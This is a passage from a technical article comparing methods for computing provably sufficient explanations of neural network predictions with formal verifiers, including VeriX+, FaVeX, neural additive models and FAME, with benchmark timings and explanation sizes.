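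The comparison does not include a run of greedy deletion with CORA on the same network. The team did include one on the three main collections, where abstraction made the computation between 1.6 and 2.3 times as fast. If it helped about as much here, the other differences would account for a factor of more than 100. The VeriX figure is also an old baseline. Wu, Li and colleagues have since built VeriX+, and they report that it cut the time by 90% in one of their tests.

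A test on text showed almost no saving. On a network from a competition benchmark on medical safety, the average time fell from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds, with standard deviations of more than 0.2 seconds. Bassan and colleagues attribute the small saving to the network's few nonlinear neurons, which leave little to merge. Both methods gave explanations averaging 6.67 features, as expected when both run to the end. These features are coordinates of a numerical representation of the sentence, so the explanation would not show which words mattered.

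### Comparison with Anchors and SIS

Finally, the team compared greedy deletion and Algorithm 2 with Anchors and SIS ("sufficient input subsets"), two established tools that offer no proofs. They generated explanations for 100 images from each collection and checked how many were sufficient within the chosen radius. For Anchors, 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on GTSRB. For SIS, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%. All the explanations from greedy deletion and Algorithm 2 were sufficient by construction.

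Neither tool was designed to pass this test. Anchors is meant to find only almost sufficient sets, so it accepts some exceptions. SIS searches for a small set of features that keeps the network's confidence above a threshold when all the others are masked. Both tools test much larger changes to the image than the proofs cover, but only some of the possible changes. The results show that users should not treat an explanation from either tool as a guarantee, but they don't show that the provable explanations identify more of what the network relies on when an image changes substantially. The true shares of sufficient explanations may also be somewhat higher if the team used CORA for the check, because CORA can fail to prove that a set is sufficient when it is.

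Anchors was much faster, averaging at most 1.2 seconds per image. SIS took 323 seconds on MNIST, more than twice as long as Algorithm 2 and longer than greedy deletion, although Bassan and colleagues describe both tools as faster.

On GTSRB, the team also measured how much of each explanation lay inside the area that human annotators had marked as the sign. The share was 93% for Algorithm 2 and 60% for Anchors. Some of this gap probably comes from how the two methods select pixels rather than from Algorithm 2's use of proofs. Anchors divides an image into segments and selects whole segments, which can extend beyond the edge of the sign, while Algorithm 2 decides on each pixel separately.

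## Other ways of cutting the cost in 2025 and 2026

Merging neurons makes each query faster, but greedy deletion still needs at least one query for every feature. Other researchers and several members of the same team have tried other ways to reduce the computation. Three of the four approaches below still use a verifier, and none of the papers on those three compares its method directly with the 2025 one. They also use different networks, radii and hardware, so the published times do not show which method is fastest.

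The fourth approach, presented by Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, uses no verifier. It trains a network to output both a prediction and a score for each feature, and the features that score above a threshold form the explanation. During training, the network processes each input a second time, with the features in the explanation held at their values and the others changed. Training rewards correct predictions, explanations that preserve the prediction in the second pass, and small explanations. Without the reward for small explanations, the network could select every feature, which is always sufficient. Once trained, the network needs no verifier queries to explain a prediction, so the limits of verifiers no longer restrict its size. Training makes explanations more likely to be sufficient but does not prove that they are, so some untested change may still flip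 the prediction. The method also cannot explain an existing network without retraining it.

### Reusing work between queries

VeriX+, the 2024 successor to VeriX by Wu, Li and colleagues, reduces the number of queries by trying to free many features at once. If the proof fails for a batch, VeriX+ splits the batch in half and tries each half, down to single features. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, this gives the same explanation as freeing features one at a time. VeriX+ also tries features in a better order than VeriX. For each feature, it computes how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that feature changed, and it starts with the features that matter least.

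In December 2025, De Palma and colleagues introduced FaVeX, which adds ways to reuse work between queries. Consecutive queries often differ by a single feature, but a verifier normally starts each one from scratch. When bounds on the output are too loose for a proof, many complete verifiers split one ReLU after another into its two cases until they settle every case. FaVeX saves the list of cases from one query and starts the next with it.

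FaVeX also reuses results from its search for counterexamples. It starts from the input that came closest to changing the prediction in the previous search and varies only the newly freed features. This covers a small part of the region, but one where a counterexample is more likely. Finally, FaVeX stops using batches once the verifier has failed to free a single feature, because long runs of irrelevant features are unlikely after that point.

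FaVeX was much faster on small networks. For images of traffic signs and a network with 100 ReLUs, an explanation took 688 seconds when the program tested pixels one at a time, 477 seconds with batches in the style of VeriX+, and 30 seconds with FaVeX. All three methods used the same verifier and produced explanations with the same average size, 287 pixels. Reusing saved cases cut the time from 477 seconds to 275, the new counterexample search cut it to 55, and dropping the batches cut it to 30.

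This gain was much smaller on a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 ReLUs, where FaVeX took 6,533 seconds per image and one-at-a-time testing took 6,869. Batches alone were slower than either, at 8,284 seconds, because most pixels had to stay in the explanation, so most batches failed. Saving cases made almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many ReLUs, a split that helps with one query is unlikely to help with the next. FaVeX helped more on digits, where it cut the time for a network of the same design from 7,980 to 4,447 seconds.

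### When the verifier cannot decide

De Palma and colleagues also propose a different definition of a good explanation. In their view, minimality is a useful ideal, but it assumes a complete verifier, as the minimality proof for the 2025 method does, and time limits rule that out on large networks. Greedy deletion keeps every feature that the verifier could not decide, and the user cannot tell these from features that really affect the prediction.

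They instead sort the features into three groups:

- **Irrelevant:** the verifier has proved that all these features can move together without changing the prediction.
- **Decisive:** the verifier has found a counterexample when the feature moves along with the irrelevant and unknown ones.
- **Unknown:** the verifier has run out of time.

The decisive and unknown features together form the explanation, which is still provably sufficient. If the verifier is complete, there are no unknown features and the explanation is minimal in the usual sense.

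During the search, greedy deletion fixes an undecided feature for all later queries, whereas the new definition lets it keep varying. The region therefore keeps growing, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

The effect was large on the CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 ReLUs. The figures below are averages for a radius of 16/255 and a limit of 60 seconds per query.

| | Standard definition | Three groups |
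|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 25,487 s (about 7 hours) | 6,533 s (under 2 hours) |
| Pixels in the explanation | 731 | 733 |
| Pixels with a counterexample | 0 | 467 |
| Undecided pixels | 731 | 266 |

Both columns come from FaVeX, so the time saved is due to the new definition. This is probably because a query ends as soon as the verifier finds a counterexample, while an undecided query can run for its full minute. The averages cover only three images. On a smaller network with 24,600 ReLUs, tested on ten images at half the radius, the time fell from 8,984 to 1,151 seconds, and the number of pixels with a counterexample rose from 0 to 210.

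A decisive feature is not necessarily one that the explanation needs. Its counterexample may also change unknown features, which the finished explanation holds fixed. This happens in a nine-feature example from De Palma and colleagues. The standard method frees feature 8 and returns {6, 7, 9}. Under the new definition, undecided feature 7 keeps moving, the verifier finds a counterexample for feature 8, and the explanation becomes {6, 7, 8, 9}. Feature 8 counts as decisive, although the other three features are already sufficient without it. (The result also breaks a condition in their formal definition, which says that the verifier must be unable to free any remaining feature together with the irrelevant ones.)

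The large network has about 22 times as many ReLUs as the largest CIFAR-10 network in the 2025 tests, and the radius is 63 times as large, at 16 brightness levels instead of a quarter of one. But the network's developers had trained it specifically to make robustness proofs easier, and the explanations were far from concise. They covered 72% of the image, and the 467 decisive pixels, which are the more informative part, made up 46% of the image by themselves.

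### Networks that add up one feature at a time

Another way to reduce the cost is to choose a network that is easier to explain. The five authors of the 2025 method, together with Volkan Şahin and Jan Křetínský, took this route in February 2026. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study models that give each feature its own small network and add up the outputs:

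f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

With two classes, the model predicts the positive class if the total is at least 0. People can plot each fᵢ to see how the output depends on feature i. But the effect of one feature on the total can never depend on the value of another. The team tested the method on tables of medical and credit data, where such models are common.

The sum makes it possible to find a smallest explanation, which is usually out of reach for other neural networks. Suppose the model predicts the positive class. The worst-case effect of feature i is the most that it can lower the total:

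Δᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − min fᵢ(zᵢ), where the minimum covers all zᵢ with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

Together, free features can lower the total by up to the sum of their Δ values. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when the Δ values of the features outside it add up to at most f(x). To free as many features as possible, the algorithm should start with those that have the smallest Δ values.

For example, let f(x) be 3 and let five features have effects of 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 2.5. Freeing the first three can lower the total by at most 2.5, so fixing the last two is enough. Greedy deletion in an unlucky order might first free the feature with effect 2.5 and then the one with 0.5. That uses up the whole margin, so the other three features have to stay fixed. Both explanations are minimal, but only the one with two features is smallest.

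Bassan and colleagues prove the general result by swapping features. If a sufficient set contains a feature with a smaller effect than one outside it, swapping the two leaves the set sufficient. Repeated swaps turn any sufficient set of k features into the k features with the largest effects, so if those k are not sufficient, no other set of k features is.

Sorting also saves queries, because the algorithm only has to find the point in the list at which the features with the largest effects become sufficient. It can do this by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about ten queries on the full model for 1,000 features, compared with 1,000 for greedy deletion.

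Sorting the features requires further queries, because finding the exact minimum of each fᵢ usually takes too much computation. The algorithm starts with an interval that contains the minimum and uses the verifier to check whether fᵢ stays above the midpoint, which rules out half of the interval. It continues until the intervals of different features no longer overlap, which is enough to sort them. Each query involves one small network with a single input, and many can run in parallel. Features with nearly equal effects need more queries, but for ReLU models the team proves that the total number of queries grows at most linearly with the number of bits needed to write down the model.

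The experiments compared this method with greedy deletion, which started with the least sensitive features:

| Data | Features, sorted search | Time | Features, greedy deletion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

The new method was faster than greedy deletion on two of the three data sets. On FICO HELOC, a home-equity credit data set, it took 27% longer but gave a much smaller explanation. The CREDIT result shows that a good order can sometimes bring greedy deletion very close to the smallest explanation, though it doesn't guarantee finding the smallest one.

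The team also tried replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Explanations then took five to seven seconds, but a verifier could confirm only 31% of them on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC. So even plots of these simple one-feature functions may miss the values that matter.

The guarantee is stronger than the 2025 method's because the explanation is the smallest possible, not just minimal. But it has the same weakness. Bassan and colleagues state that they rely on a complete verifier and that such verifiers often have numerical tolerances and time limits.

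### Freeing many features with one calculation

FAME ("formal abstract minimal explanation"), which Boumazouza and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, works on ordinary networks. The effects of features do not simply add up in these networks, so FAME uses bounds in which they do. The word "abstract" refers to approximate bounds on the full network's outputs, and FAME does not merge any neurons.

Let c be the predicted class and i a rival. For a given region of inputs, a program computes a linear function that is always at least as large as the rival's lead over c. Let bᵢ be the value of this function at the original input, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to it by moving within the radius. For a set A of features, the batch certificate is

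Φ(A) = the largest value, over all rivals i, of bᵢ + the sum of cᵢⱼ for j in A.

If Φ(A) is at most 0, no other class can score higher than the predicted class, so all the features in A can be free at once. The certificate covers the worst case in which they all change. Separate queries for each feature could not establish this, because two features that don't change the prediction individually may change it together.

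Choosing the largest possible A is a packing problem. Each rival has a budget of −bᵢ, and each freed feature uses part of every budget. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20, and three features would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. FAME compares the largest share of any budget that each feature would use, which is 40%, 70% and 30%, and starts with the smallest. It frees the third feature and then the first, which together use (5, 11). Adding the second would bring the total to (12, 15), which exceeds the first budget, so that feature stays fixed for now. In the main tests, this simple rule was about 9 to 12 times as fast as an exact solver in a single round, and its explanations had fewer than nine extra features on average.

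When every feature can change, the bounds may be so loose over such a large region that bᵢ is already positive, and then FAME cannot free any features. It therefore computes bounds that hold when any m or fewer features change, and frees at most m features in one batch. It tries different values of m and keeps the largest batch. Then it computes new bounds with those features free and repeats the process. Finally, it tests the remaining features with the same kind of bounds.

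The resulting explanation is sufficient, but it is minimal only in the sense that these bounds cannot free any other single feature. To guarantee true minimality, FAME can pass the explanation to VeriX+, which uses a complete verifier. The table gives the average number of features and the time for each option.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
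| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

In the last row, FAME was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and gave a smaller explanation, even though only the VeriX+ explanation was guaranteed to be minimal. This can happen because a network can have many minimal explanations of different sizes. Adding the guarantee raised FAME's time to 138 seconds, only a quarter less than VeriX+ took alone, and did not reduce the average size. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were larger than those from VeriX+ (333 features against 313).

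These four networks are tiny, with only 20 ReLUs each according to the layer lists in the appendix. The experiment on a residual network, in which some connections skip layers, is a better test of scale. Judging by its layer sizes, this CIFAR-10 network has roughly 6,000 ReLUs, fewer than the largest network in the 2025 tests. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. With a radius of 2/255, one round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

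For the full procedure, however, Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241 freed pixels, which leaves 783 in the explanation. The full procedure adds a final step that can only free more pixels, so the two averages are inconsistent unless they cover different images. The main results have a similar problem on the fully connected traffic-sign network, where a single round left 243 features in the explanation and repeated rounds left 333, although each round should only make the explanation smaller. The paper explains neither discrepancy.

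Boumazouza and colleagues describe the 2025 method as complementary to FAME. The 2025 method reduces the computation each query takes, while the batch certificate reduces the number of features that need a query. A program could free a first batch with the certificate and then run the 2025 method on the remaining features, but neither paper tests that combination.
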